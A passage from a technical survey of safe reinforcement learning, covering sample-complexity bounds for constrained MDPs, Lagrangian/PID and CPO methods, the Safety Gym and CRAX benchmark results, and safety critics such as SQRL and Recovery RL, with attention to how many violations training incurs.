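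These are only upper bounds, and earlier results suggest they are too high. Buckley and colleagues cite an earlier relaxed bound that grows only with the logarithm of $q$, though it has $S^2$ in place of $S$. They also cite an earlier strict bound that grows in proportion to $q$ but has a sixth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of a fifth. At $\gamma=0.9$, that older formula gives the smaller number with four or more constraints. The number of samples each additional constraint must add is therefore still unclear.

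Other systems run indefinitely and are judged by their average performance per step. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study this case with a generative model. Two quantities replace the discount factor. $B$ bounds the expected time before the system settles into the states it keeps returning to, and $L$ bounds how much the starting state affects the total reward or safety cost. Relaxed feasibility requires on the order of $SA(B+L)/\varepsilon^2$ samples, and strict feasibility requires on the order of $SA(B+L)/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$.

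Wei and colleagues' upper bounds assume a limit on how much discounted totals vary under each policy. The part of their matching lower bound that depends on $B$ covers only algorithms that, like theirs, sample every state and action equally often. An algorithm that chose its queries more selectively might need fewer samples than that part requires. The part that depends on $L$ applies to selective algorithms too, and it also contains the factor $1/\zeta^2$.

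The results for a single constraint follow the same pattern:

| Setting | Relaxed | Strict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, queries to a simulator (Vaswani and colleagues) | $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $SA/((1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$ |
| Episodes of $H$ steps, online (Liu and colleagues) | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^5/(\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $1/(\zeta/H)^2$ |
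| Long-run average, queries to a simulator (Wei and colleagues) | $SA(B+L)/\varepsilon^2$ | $SA(B+L)/(\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $1/\zeta^2$ |

In each case, the ratio is one over the square of the safety margin, where the margin is expressed as a share of the largest possible safety cost. A 10% margin gives a ratio of 100, and a 1% margin gives 10,000. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) derives a lower bound with the same dependence on the margin and the discount factor for agents that train on a collection of related tasks before starting a new one.

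### Where the theorems stop

All the bounds in the table contain $S$, the number of states. A robot that sees through a camera can receive so many different images that these bounds are not directly useful for it. Practical methods rely on neural networks that treat similar images alike. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) comes closer to this setting by assuming that a fixed set of features describes the problem. Its proof shows that tightening the limit by one unit reduces the reward by at most $1/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$, as in the argument above. The reason for the extra samples therefore does not depend on listing every state, although the result still requires suitable features.

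Even for small problems, the formulas are poor forecasts of how many samples training needs. If the vase robot has 1,000 states, five actions and 200 steps per crossing, and its total reward must be within 10 of the best possible 200, the online bound without any constraint is about 400 million crossings. The formulas are more useful for showing how the number of crossings changes when the budget tightens.

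Every row of the table also concerns expected safety cost. Limiting the probability of a bad run requires a different theorem. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives a lower bound for constraints on such probabilities, using problems in which every reward is zero, so the learner only has to find a safe policy. The learner still needs at least order $SA/((1-\gamma)\rho^2)$ samples, where $\rho$ measures how much room the constraint leaves. Giving up reward therefore can't remove all the extra sampling under this kind of constraint.

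Prior knowledge can remove the need for some of the extra samples. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) studies policies that must stay safe even if the environment differs somewhat from the one sampled. If the learner already knows which states each action could lead to, it can satisfy the constraint on every run and keep the same reward guarantee. Nobody has proved a lower bound for these robust problems, so it is still unknown whether a constraint makes them harder to learn.

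The theorems that assume a generative model bound the number of queries but not the violations those queries would cause, which is their biggest gap for the argument about violations during training. Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm tries every action in every state equally often, including moving at full speed towards a vase. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot it would be close to the worst possible way to collect data, even though the finished policy would be within budget.

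### Safe exploration with almost no extra samples

A theorem by Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, seems to contradict all of this. They require safety both during exploration and afterwards, and conclude that this hardly increases the number of samples.

In reward-free learning, the agent explores before it receives a reward function, then has to find a good policy for that function without exploring further. In the version by Huang and colleagues, the agent also starts with a baseline policy known to be safe by some margin.

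The Tabular-SWEET algorithm begins by running the baseline policy. After each episode, it updates its estimate of the environment and a bound on how wrong that estimate could be. Once the estimate is accurate enough for the baseline, the algorithm also considers other policies, but only those whose estimated safety cost plus possible error stays within the limit. Among these, it runs the one with the largest possible error, and it stops when that error is small. With high probability, every policy it runs keeps its expected safety cost within the limit.

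The agent still has to learn about routes that would break the limit if it took them every time, so it mixes them with safe behaviour. Suppose a shortcut causes 20 contacts per crossing, the baseline causes none and the limit is an average of two. The robot can then take the shortcut on at most one crossing in ten, so it collects data about the shortcut a tenth as fast.

For $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, exploration without a constraint takes about $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With safe exploration, and no constraint on the later task, the bound becomes

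$$\frac{HS^2A}{\bar\zeta^{\,2}}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right).$$

Here $\bar\zeta$ is the Slater constant of the exploration limit and $\kappa$ is the baseline's distance below that limit. The term with $\kappa$ does not grow as the required accuracy increases.

The title's "nearly no additional" is true if the safety margin $\bar\zeta$ is counted as a constant, because the bound's dependence on $S$, $A$, $H$ and $\varepsilon$ stays the same. The factor $1/\bar\zeta^2$ is the ratio from the table in another form. Huang and colleagues scale reward and safety cost so that neither can total more than 1 in an episode, which makes $\bar\zeta$ equal to $\zeta/H$. For the vase robot, with two contacts allowed in 200 steps, $\bar\zeta$ is at most 0.01 and the factor is at least 10,000. If the later task has a different constraint with an equally small margin, the bound includes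 a second factor of 10,000. The result is therefore compatible with the lower bound for strict feasibility.

The baseline in this comparison is also high, because an agent that prepares for every possible reward needs about $S$ times as many episodes as one that knows its task, or about 1,000 times as many when there are 1,000 states. Safety adds little to the order of this larger number, but this doesn't show that it would add little for an agent with one known task.

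Knowing a baseline does not remove the lower bound either. In the problems that Vaswani and colleagues use for their proof, the safest route is always the same. Even a learner that knew this route from the beginning would have to test all the other actions to find the one that differs. The baseline does let the agent stay within the limit from the start while it collects data, which the generative-model theorems do not attempt to guarantee.

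A second version of the algorithm handles much larger state spaces if a few hidden features determine what happens next. Its bound does not directly contain the number of states, but the baseline's distance below the limit now affects the main term. A baseline with $\kappa=0.1$ makes that term 100 times larger than in a constraint-free run, so an overly risky baseline makes learning slower as well as less safe.

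Both versions limit only the expected safety cost of each episode, so the robot still makes 20 contacts whenever it takes the shortcut.

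## Learning reward and safety in the same run

Practical methods use neural networks instead of the tables of states in these theorems, but most still learn about reward and safety from the same interactions. Even so, they can need extra interactions to find the right balance between reward and safety, and additional runs, later discarded, to tune how they search for it.

In this section, a violation means that the average safety cost per episode exceeds the budget, and an unsafe step is a step with a safety cost of 1.

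### The Lagrangian method as a loop

The weight $\lambda$ that a Lagrangian method places on safety cost is, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, a learned price of violating the constraint. The loop, in the form used by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, runs as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
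2. Average the reward and the safety cost per episode. Call the second average $\hat J_c$.
3. Raise the weight if $\hat J_c$ is over the budget $d$ and lower it if $\hat J_c$ is under, but never below zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + K_I(\hat J_c - d)\big).$$

4. Change the policy slightly in the direction that increases $(J_r-\lambda J_c)/(1+\lambda)$.
5. Use the same batch to update two value estimates, one for future reward and one for future safety cost. Then start again.

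The constant $K_I$ sets how quickly the weight $\lambda$ changes. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the policy updates at a steady size. With $\lambda=0$ the update considers only reward, and with $\lambda=9$ safety cost has nine tenths of the influence. Stooke and colleagues estimate the values of reward and safety cost separately because the weight can change quickly, and a single estimate of reward minus penalty would then be out of date.

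### Why the weight overshoots

The weight is in effect a running total of past violations, so it responds late. Suppose each policy update adds four contacts per crossing, because shortcuts earn more reward, and removes $\lambda$ contacts, because of the penalty. Contacts then hold steady when the weight $\lambda$ is 4. The budget is two contacts, $K_I$ is 0.25, and the robot starts with ten contacts and a weight of zero.

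The weight passes 4 after the second batch, but the robot is averaging 12 contacts by then, so the weight keeps rising. It reaches 9.1 before contacts get close to the budget, and they drop to zero after the next update. While there are no contacts, the weight falls by only 0.5 per batch. The robot touches nothing for eleven batches, perhaps because it hardly moves. Contacts start rising again once the weight drops below 4.

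These numbers are invented, but Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found a similar lag in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe area. A method with this kind of weight stayed roughly within its limit until the robot learned to run, at about the 350th update. Running suddenly made unsafe behaviour more rewarding, and the weight could not rise fast enough to offset this. On simpler tasks, they tried starting with a very high weight, which kept the robot safe but could reduce its reward substantially.

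*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the ideal weight for a fixed policy is zero when safety cost is below the budget and the largest allowed value when it is above. Calculating this weight for the current policy is therefore not a solution, because the weight jumps between the two values even if the estimate of safety cost is perfect. The paper proposes a smoothed rule that raises the weight gradually as the violation grows.

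According to Stooke and colleagues, proofs that Lagrangian methods reach a safe policy have relied on the penalty weight changing more slowly than the policy. The agent may therefore go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect, so the condition used to guarantee a safe final policy can make training less safe.

### Adding two terms to the weight

Engineers call a rule that acts on accumulated error integral control. Stooke and colleagues add the two other parts of a standard PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative):

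$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P(\hat J_c-d)+K_I\,I+K_D\max(0,\ \hat J_c-\hat J_c^{\,\text{previous}})\big).$$

$I$ is the running total of past violations. The proportional term responds to the current violation and disappears when the violation ends. The derivative term ignores falls in safety cost but responds to any rise, even within the budget, so it can act before a violation occurs. The running total is necessary because without it a small violation could persist indefinitely.

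Adding only a proportional term, with $K_P=1$, changes the invented example considerably:

| Batch | Contacts, ordinary weight | Ordinary weight | Contacts, with proportional term | Weight with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

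Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that settled slowly, on most of the simulated robot tasks they tried with the ordinary weight. Raising $K_I$ removed the oscillations but eventually reduced reward, because the weight swung between extremes and interrupted task learning. Adding a proportional term kept the weight fairly steady and let the agent improve its reward at every update. On one task with a four-legged robot, the proportional term produced combinations of high reward and few violations that the ordinary method did not reach at any value of $K_I$.

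Rescaling the safety part of each policy update to match the size of the reward part also reduced the need for tuning. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the right weight on safety also grows tenfold, and the old controller settings no longer suit the problem. With rescaling, learning was nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales, which could save whole training runs otherwise spent on tuning.

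PID control has not shown an advantage in every comparison. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a PID weight and an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, the average safety cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the 99th percentile was worse with PID (83 versus 64).

Researchers are still working on the oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances to the safety cost. Its method includes the ordinary and PID rules as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the oscillation gets worse when a neural network sets a different weight for each state, partly because the network may penalise safe states near hazards.

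### Solving a constrained step instead

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, has no weight to carry over from one update to the next. Achiam and colleagues designed it to choose each new policy $\pi_{k+1}$ by solving a small constrained problem around the current policy $\pi_k$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[A_r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[A_c]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\qquad D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

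The advantage $A_r$ is how much more reward an action brings than the current policy's average from the same state, and $A_c$ is the same measure for safety cost. $D$ measures how much the new policy differs from the current one. The method maximizes the gain in reward while keeping the predicted safety cost within the budget and the new policy close enough to the current one for the predictions to be useful.

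With large neural networks, CPO can solve this problem only approximately. It assumes that reward and safety cost change linearly over a small step, then computes a new weight from scratch. If the proposed step fails a check against the sampled estimates, CPO shortens it and checks again. If no allowed step would meet the budget, it takes a step to reduce safety cost, regardless of reward. All of this requires more computation but no additional interactions.

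For an exact solution, Achiam and colleagues prove that

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average change in safety cost, in any state, from following the new policy's actions instead of the old one's. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Discounted safety cost cannot exceed 100 when each step costs at most 1. The bound therefore tells an engineer nothing once $\epsilon$ reaches about 0.07. It explains why small steps help, but it does not guarantee safety throughout a realistic run.

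In the original experiments, CPO kept safety cost near the limit, while a method with a learned weight often corrected too much or too little. In most of these experiments, CPO also used a learned model to predict the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, and added that probability to the safety cost. This gave CPO a safety margin, but CPO stayed close to the limit even without it.

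### Safety Gym in 2019

Two years later, Ray and colleagues got the opposite result on Safety Gym. The benchmark had 18 constrained tasks, one for each combination of three robots, three jobs and two difficulty levels. They trained each method on each task with three random seeds. Runs lasted 10 million interactions for the Point and Car robots and 100 million for the four-legged Doggo. Each episode had 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25 unsafe steps.

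The table shows averages over all 18 tasks relative to PPO, which does not account for safety. TRPO is the older unconstrained method that CPO builds on. Final violation is the excess over 25 at the end of training, and cost rate covers every step of the run.

| | Final return | Final violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
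| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

PPO-Lagrangian almost eliminated the final violation and had about a quarter of PPO's cost rate, but it earned only a quarter of PPO's return. CPO kept most of the return by staying well over the budget. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's overshoot to approximation errors and infer that their tasks were harder than those in the earlier study. They also left out CPO's learned failure predictor, and they warn that their hand-tuned settings may not give any method's best performance. Joshua Achiam was an author of both studies, so unfamiliarity with CPO is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

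The averages don't show that PPO-Lagrangian failed on the Doggo robot. It earned a normalised return of 0.0 even after 100 million interactions, although unconstrained PPO learned to walk and reach its goals.

These results aren't enough to compute the ratio $k/m$ from the earlier calculation. The cost rate suggests that $m$ is about four, but there is no value for $k$ because PPO-Lagrangian never reached PPO's performance. PPO's return may be impossible to match within the budget, since PPO could drive through hazards. Separating the effect of the budget from slow learning would require a third agent that starts with a finished safety component, and Safety Gym had none.

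Even a run that meets the budget exactly involves a lot of unsafe behaviour. A limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 allows

$$\frac{25}{1{,}000}\times 10{,}000{,}000 = 250{,}000$$

unsafe steps in a 10-million-step run, and 2.5 million in a Doggo run. This might be acceptable in a simulator, but nobody would let a real robot hit people or furniture that often.

Ray and colleagues also give a reason why methods of this kind can't reduce the number of unsafe events very far. Standard model-free learners without a replay buffer, which stores old interactions for reuse, "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them." If the vase robot stops touching vases, its next batches contain no contacts, so it can no longer learn the cost of contact from them. Its networks retain some of what they learned, but later updates can overwrite it. In a Lagrangian method, the weight also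 falls whenever the robot is below its budget, which encourages it to take more risks until it reaches the limit again.

### Long violations and short ones

The cost rate is the same whether a robot touches a vase for one step on ten separate occasions or pushes it across the floor for ten consecutive steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, therefore measure the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in each episode, as a share of the episode's length. In a 200-step crossing by the vase robot, the ten separate touches score 0.005 and the long push scores 0.05.

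The expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) uses the highest score in each batch of episodes. It is the average of the worst tenth of these batch scores, calculated separately for the first, middle and last third of training. On one simple navigation task, CPO and an off-policy method called WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC's worst violations lasted much longer.

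For the on-policy methods, EMCC generally fell during training, which suggests that their most dangerous exploration came early. The off-policy methods showed no clear trend. Comparing the two groups needs care because the on-policy methods ran 10 or 20 episodes per batch and the off-policy methods ran one. The worst of 20 episodes tends to be worse than a single episode even if both policies are equally safe. CPO's lower score is therefore more convincing than the cases where an off-policy method scored lower.

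A low EMCC can also be misleading by itself. On three of the navigation tasks, a Lagrangian method had a low EMCC late in training because it had learned to take the shortest path through the forbidden area. Its final safety cost was about 9, against a limit of 5.

### CRAX and runs of 500 million steps

*CRAX*, released in June 2026, repeats this kind of comparison on a much larger scale. It has eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each method trains for 500 million steps per run, with ten random seeds and a safety budget of 25 per episode. CRAX runs thousands of simulations at once on a graphics processor, which makes training up to 200 times faster than on comparable benchmarks that use ordinary processors. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one graphics processor and would have taken nearly a year on the older Safety-Gymnasium.

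The final policies do not point to a single best method:

| Method | How it treats safety cost | Within budget, out of 24 | Best reward within budget, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts a fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a weight | 23 | 2 |
| PPO with PID | Adjusts the weight with PID control | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 6 | 1 |
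| P3O | Raises the penalty while over budget | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Solves a limited step, as CPO does | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward and safety updates | 14 | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliably safe method but rarely had the highest reward. Even a slight excess over the safety limit counts as a failure. At the middle level, PPO with PID failed on four tasks with safety costs between 25.2 and 26.5. It would have passed all four under relaxed feasibility, with an allowance of 1.5.

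CRAX also measures how early each method earns its reward, by averaging reward over the whole run and dividing by the best final reward of any constrained method. On the easiest level, P3O scored 0.59, PPO-Lagrangian 0.51 and PPO with PID 0.48. P3O scored higher than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but it had the largest violations during training on all but one task. On a task where a humanoid robot had to stay below a speed limit, P3O's average excess over the budget during training was larger than the budget itself.

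Among these methods, the fastest learner generally violated the budget most, which complicates Mhamed and Gu's suggestion that slow learning exposes an agent to more violations. But the runs all had the same length, so they don't show how many violations each method committed before reaching a particular reward.

PPO with PID had smaller violations than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either went over budget, which agrees with Stooke and colleagues. On two tasks no method ever went over budget, and even PPO finished within it, so those tasks can't test safety during training. In two of the navigation tasks every method had noticeable violations, since the agents first had to learn which behaviour was unsafe.

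### How much depends on tuning

Some of the differences in reward come largely from a PPO setting that limits how much one update can change the policy, and have little to do with safety. On a task where a robot pushes a block, lowering this setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 81, with safety cost still close to 25. The change had similar effects on P3O and on PPO with PID, and all three methods overtook FOCOPS. The main comparison used 0.3, so the methods might rank differently with better settings.

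Finding such settings requires many interactions. The tables for the ordinary learning settings alone imply 378 runs of 300 million steps, or about 113 billion steps. A real robot acting ten times a second would need about 360 years to complete them. Safety cost was less sensitive than reward to most of these settings, so tuning mainly helped the agents earn more reward within the same budget.

Random variation between runs is another problem. Averaged over the CRAX tasks, the 95% confidence interval around the final score extended about 40% above and below the mean with three seeds, and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the result looked more certain than it did after twenty runs. Safety Gym's comparisons with three seeds per task may be similarly uncertain.

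Software can also affect the number of training steps needed. PPO-Lagrangian reached its highest reward after about 1 million steps in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, on nearly the same four-legged running task. The simulators and the details of PPO differed. An apparent doubling of $k$ could therefore come from the software, unless the methods being compared run in the same implementation.

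### Tighter budgets, easier tasks and reused data

In CRAX, lowering PPO-Lagrangian's budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward by more than raising it to 35 increased reward. The mixing argument for the theoretical bounds predicts the same asymmetry for the best possible policies, because each further cut in the budget removes risks that earn more reward than those removed before.

Training on easier versions first can help without increasing the total number of interactions. CRAX split the same 500 million steps equally among the three difficulty levels and tested the result on the hardest. This improved performance on a path-walking task and one where a humanoid robot had to crouch under a low ceiling. It also helped most methods on a reaching task but did not help on a navigation task.

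In another experiment, an agent trained without any constraint for the first half of the run, then continued with a safe method. This helped only on the path-walking task, where agents trained with a safe method from the start had been too cautious to use their full budget. On the reaching task, every method except FOCOPS was still over the limit at the end. This schedule would be a poor choice for a physical robot because half of the training has no safety constraint.

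CRAX also tested an off-policy Lagrangian method, which used each stored interaction about 16 times. After the same 500 million steps, neither this method nor PPO-Lagrangian was consistently better. These final scores do not show which method would have needed fewer steps to reach a lower target. Reusing data made training slower on one task, where the unconstrained off-policy method took 41 minutes per run and PPO took 13.

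### Faster training with more interactions

A simulator can reduce training time without reducing the number of interactions. PPO completes 500 million CRAX steps on the reaching task in 13 minutes, while one real robot acting ten times a second would take about 19 months to complete the same number.

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, November 2026) examines a problem with training thousands of simulated robots together. The safety budget applies to whole episodes, but most updates take place before any episode has ended. The basic setup runs 2,000 copies for ten steps each between updates, giving a batch of 20,000 interactions. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so it spans 100 updates.

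When CPO used the cost of the last finished episode, it ended with an average safety cost of 55 for one robot and 66 for another, against a budget of 25. Lim and Yoo therefore start groups of copies at different points in the episode, so that each batch contains beginnings, middles and ends. Adding their costs estimates the cost of a whole episode under the current policy. This reduced the average safety cost to 27 and 29.

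To get below 25, they tighten the budget by an allowance for sampling error, as the strict theorems do. More copies give a more accurate estimate, so the allowance can be smaller. For the simpler robot, tightening changed the results as follows:

| Copies | Interactions in the full run | Reward, no tightening | Safety cost, no tightening | Reward, with tightening | Safety cost, with tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
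| 2,000 | 10 million | 14.6 | 27.1 | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| 4,000 | 20 million | 17.3 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 |
| 8,000 | 40 million | 21.2 | 27.0 | 18.8 | 21.2 |

Tightening the constraint reduced the robot's reward by nearly half with 2,000 copies and by about a ninth with 8,000. The larger run used four times as many interactions but took only about 3.2 times as long, because the hardware handled the larger batches more efficiently.

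Lim and Yoo also tried estimating safety cost with a learned value function instead of adding up the costs the robots incurred. Even with tightening, the average cost exceeded 25 in three of six setups when they used the learned estimate, but stayed below 25 in all six when they added up the incurred costs. The allowance for sampling error doesn't cover mistakes in the learned estimate.

The massively parallel runs generally earned less reward on these navigation tasks than ordinary runs with complete episodes did after the same number of interactions. However, runs with 8,000 copies reached a similar reward in much less elapsed time. The method therefore uses more interactions to save hours, which is a good trade-off in a simulator.

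This trade-off is much less attractive with physical robots. At ten actions a second, one robot would need almost 12 days for 10 million interactions, while 2,000 robots could finish in about eight minutes. Even if all 2,000 stayed exactly at Safety Gym's limit, they would make 250,000 unsafe contacts in total.

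## Safety critics, recovery policies and human-trained blockers

The methods in the previous section train a single policy to do the task and avoid danger. Other methods leave much of the work of avoiding danger to a separate learned component that can check or replace the policy's actions. This component can remain useful when the task changes, but it has to learn to recognize danger before it can prevent it. Published comparisons often leave out the interactions and accidents that this learning requires.

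Unless otherwise noted, a violation in this section is an unsafe event such as a fall or a collision. It usually ends the episode.

### What a safety critic estimates

Let $c(s)=1$ if state $s$ is a violation and $c(s)=0$ otherwise. The safety critic $Q_c(s,a)$ rates the danger of taking action $a$ in state $s$ through a Bellman equation, which defines the danger now in terms of the danger one step later:

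$$Q_c(s,a)=c(s)+\big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma_c\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the policy takes there, and $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for danger. If the robot has already hit a vase, the value is 1, whatever happens later. Otherwise, the value is $\gamma_c$ times the expected value at the next step. With $\gamma_c=1$, the critic estimates the probability that a violation will ever happen. A smaller $\gamma_c$ gives less weight to distant violations.

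The critic learns from stored interactions. A collision first raises the critic's risk estimate for the state just before it, then gradually for earlier states along the route.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL, which uses $\gamma_c=0.7$ and rejects actions rated above 0.1 by default. If an action is certain to lead to a collision in six steps, the critic rates it $0.7^6\approx0.12$ and rejects it. If the collision is seven steps away, the rating is 0.08 and the action passes. These settings therefore give the robot only a few steps to change course.

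A safety critic's rating of an action also depends on what the robot does afterwards. Driving slowly past a vase is safe if the robot continues carefully, but dangerous if its next commands are random. A critic that learns from an early, reckless policy may therefore reject actions that would be safe under a later, more careful one.

### SQRL: failing first, then learning the task

SQRL trains in two phases. In pretraining, the agent learns a task policy and a safety critic together by practising an easier task where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator. The critic already filters actions in this phase, but the agent prefers those whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, because they are the most informative about the boundary between safe and unsafe. The critic trains on recent episodes collected with the filter on, to avoid learning from outdated reckless behaviour.

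The second phase starts the real task from the pretrained policy. At each step, the agent draws several candidate actions, discards those above the threshold and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the least dangerous one. A Lagrangian term also pushes the policy towards actions that the filter would accept.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on three simulated problems. A navigation task with lava pits took 50,000 interactions of pretraining. A four-legged robot took 500,000 to learn to walk at 0.3 metres per second before the target task of walking at 0.4. A robot hand took 1 million to practise rotating a cube by 90 degrees before attempting 135. The second phase lasted 500,000 interactions by default, so the hand's pretraining was twice as long.

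During the real task, the agent fell into the lava in about 1% of attempts. The walking robot fell about 5% of the time, and an agent without a safety critic fell roughly three times as often. The hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method, although the agent without a critic performed the rotation better.

These figures exclude failures during pretraining, for which the paper plots rates but gives no totals. The rival methods get the same pretraining, so the comparison is fair among pretrained agents. But it can't show whether the two phases together cause fewer falls than learning to walk at 0.4 metres per second from scratch. Pretraining also teaches the robot to walk, so only part of it counts as extra training for safety.

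The designer also has to tune the threshold and $\gamma_c$ for each task. Srinivasan and colleagues do this during pretraining because tuning on the real task would be unsafe. Tuning this way may add pretraining runs.

Their safety theorem states that every policy in the second phase stays below the chosen risk if the critic is exact and pretraining covered every state and action the agent will meet later. They don't make these assumptions in their experiments. A robot that goes faster or turns a cube further will probably reach some states it has never seen.

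### Recovery RL: driving into obstacles on purpose

SQRL takes a safer action from the task policy, while *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) hands control to a second policy trained only to reduce the critic's estimate of danger. The task policy optimizes only reward and regains control once the critic rates its proposed actions as safe again.

This creates a problem for learning. Suppose the task policy selects a left turn, towards a vase, and the recovery policy turns the vase robot right instead. If the task policy is trained only on the right turn, it gets no data on what happens when it selects left, and it may keep doing so. Recovery RL therefore records the outcome under the proposed action, so the task policy learns that selecting left near that vase moves the robot right. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

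The critic and the recovery policy start from a dataset that contains violations. For the navigation tasks, a simple program placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, a program guided the gripper to the block and added random movements near it. The amounts were:

| Task | Interactions before the task | Violating states among them | Interactions per violating state |
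|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 18 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 10 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 9 |
| Maze, from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 6 |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 55 |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 22 |
| Real surgical robot, from images | 6,000 | 649 | 9 |

Thananjeyan and colleagues compare methods by the ratio of task successes to violations, with one added to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the surgical robot. The ratio covers only learning on the task itself, so it leaves out violations in the data Recovery RL started with. On the two simple navigation tasks, those were nearly all of its violations, because it hardly ever hit anything while learning the task.

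As with SQRL, every comparison method that used a safety critic received the same data, but the unconstrained agent and the agent penalized for each violation did not. A full count would add hundreds or thousands of violating states to Recovery RL's total in the comparison with those two agents. On the real robot, the safety components would have to prevent more than 649 violations to offset those in their own training, unless later tasks reused the components. Violations during this training may be less harmful than accidental ones, because people can plan and supervise them.

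Recovery RL might also have needed much less pretraining data. On the block-lifting task, it still performed well with 1,000 of the usual 20,000 interactions, and got significantly worse only below that. If the smaller dataset had the same share of violations, it contained about 18 violating states. Starting with no data made performance much worse, while freezing both safety components after pretraining did less damage, so a little early data on violations mattered more than updating those components during the task.

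Recovery RL may also need fewer tuning runs. The best initial weight for the Lagrangian method it was compared with ranged from 10 to 5,000 across the tasks, whereas Recovery RL with a model-free recovery policy needed only a threshold and a discount factor. The comparison slightly favours Recovery RL, because those two settings were tuned for it and then reused for the other methods.

### Conservative Safety Critics: counting from the first step

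Bharadhwaj and colleagues require no pretraining for the safety critic and count failures from the beginning of training. Their critic deliberately overestimates danger. At each update, it minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{stored actions}}[Q_c]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy's actions}}[Q_c]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{Bellman error})^2\big].$$

The last term fits the critic to the Bellman equation. The first term lowers the estimated danger of actions the agent has already tried and raises it for actions its current policy would choose. These effects largely cancel for familiar actions, so the estimate rises mainly for new ones. A larger $\alpha$ makes the critic more cautious. If the vase robot has always passed a table on the left, the critic will tend to overestimate the danger of passing on the right until the robot has tried it.

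The agent samples up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the first whose estimated danger is below a threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimated danger. The threshold gets stricter when the previous batch of episodes had more failures.

In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. This is direct evidence against premise 3, because the critic had no uncounted failures from a separate earlier phase. The four-legged robot task is a partial exception, because the compared methods started from a controller already trained to stand.

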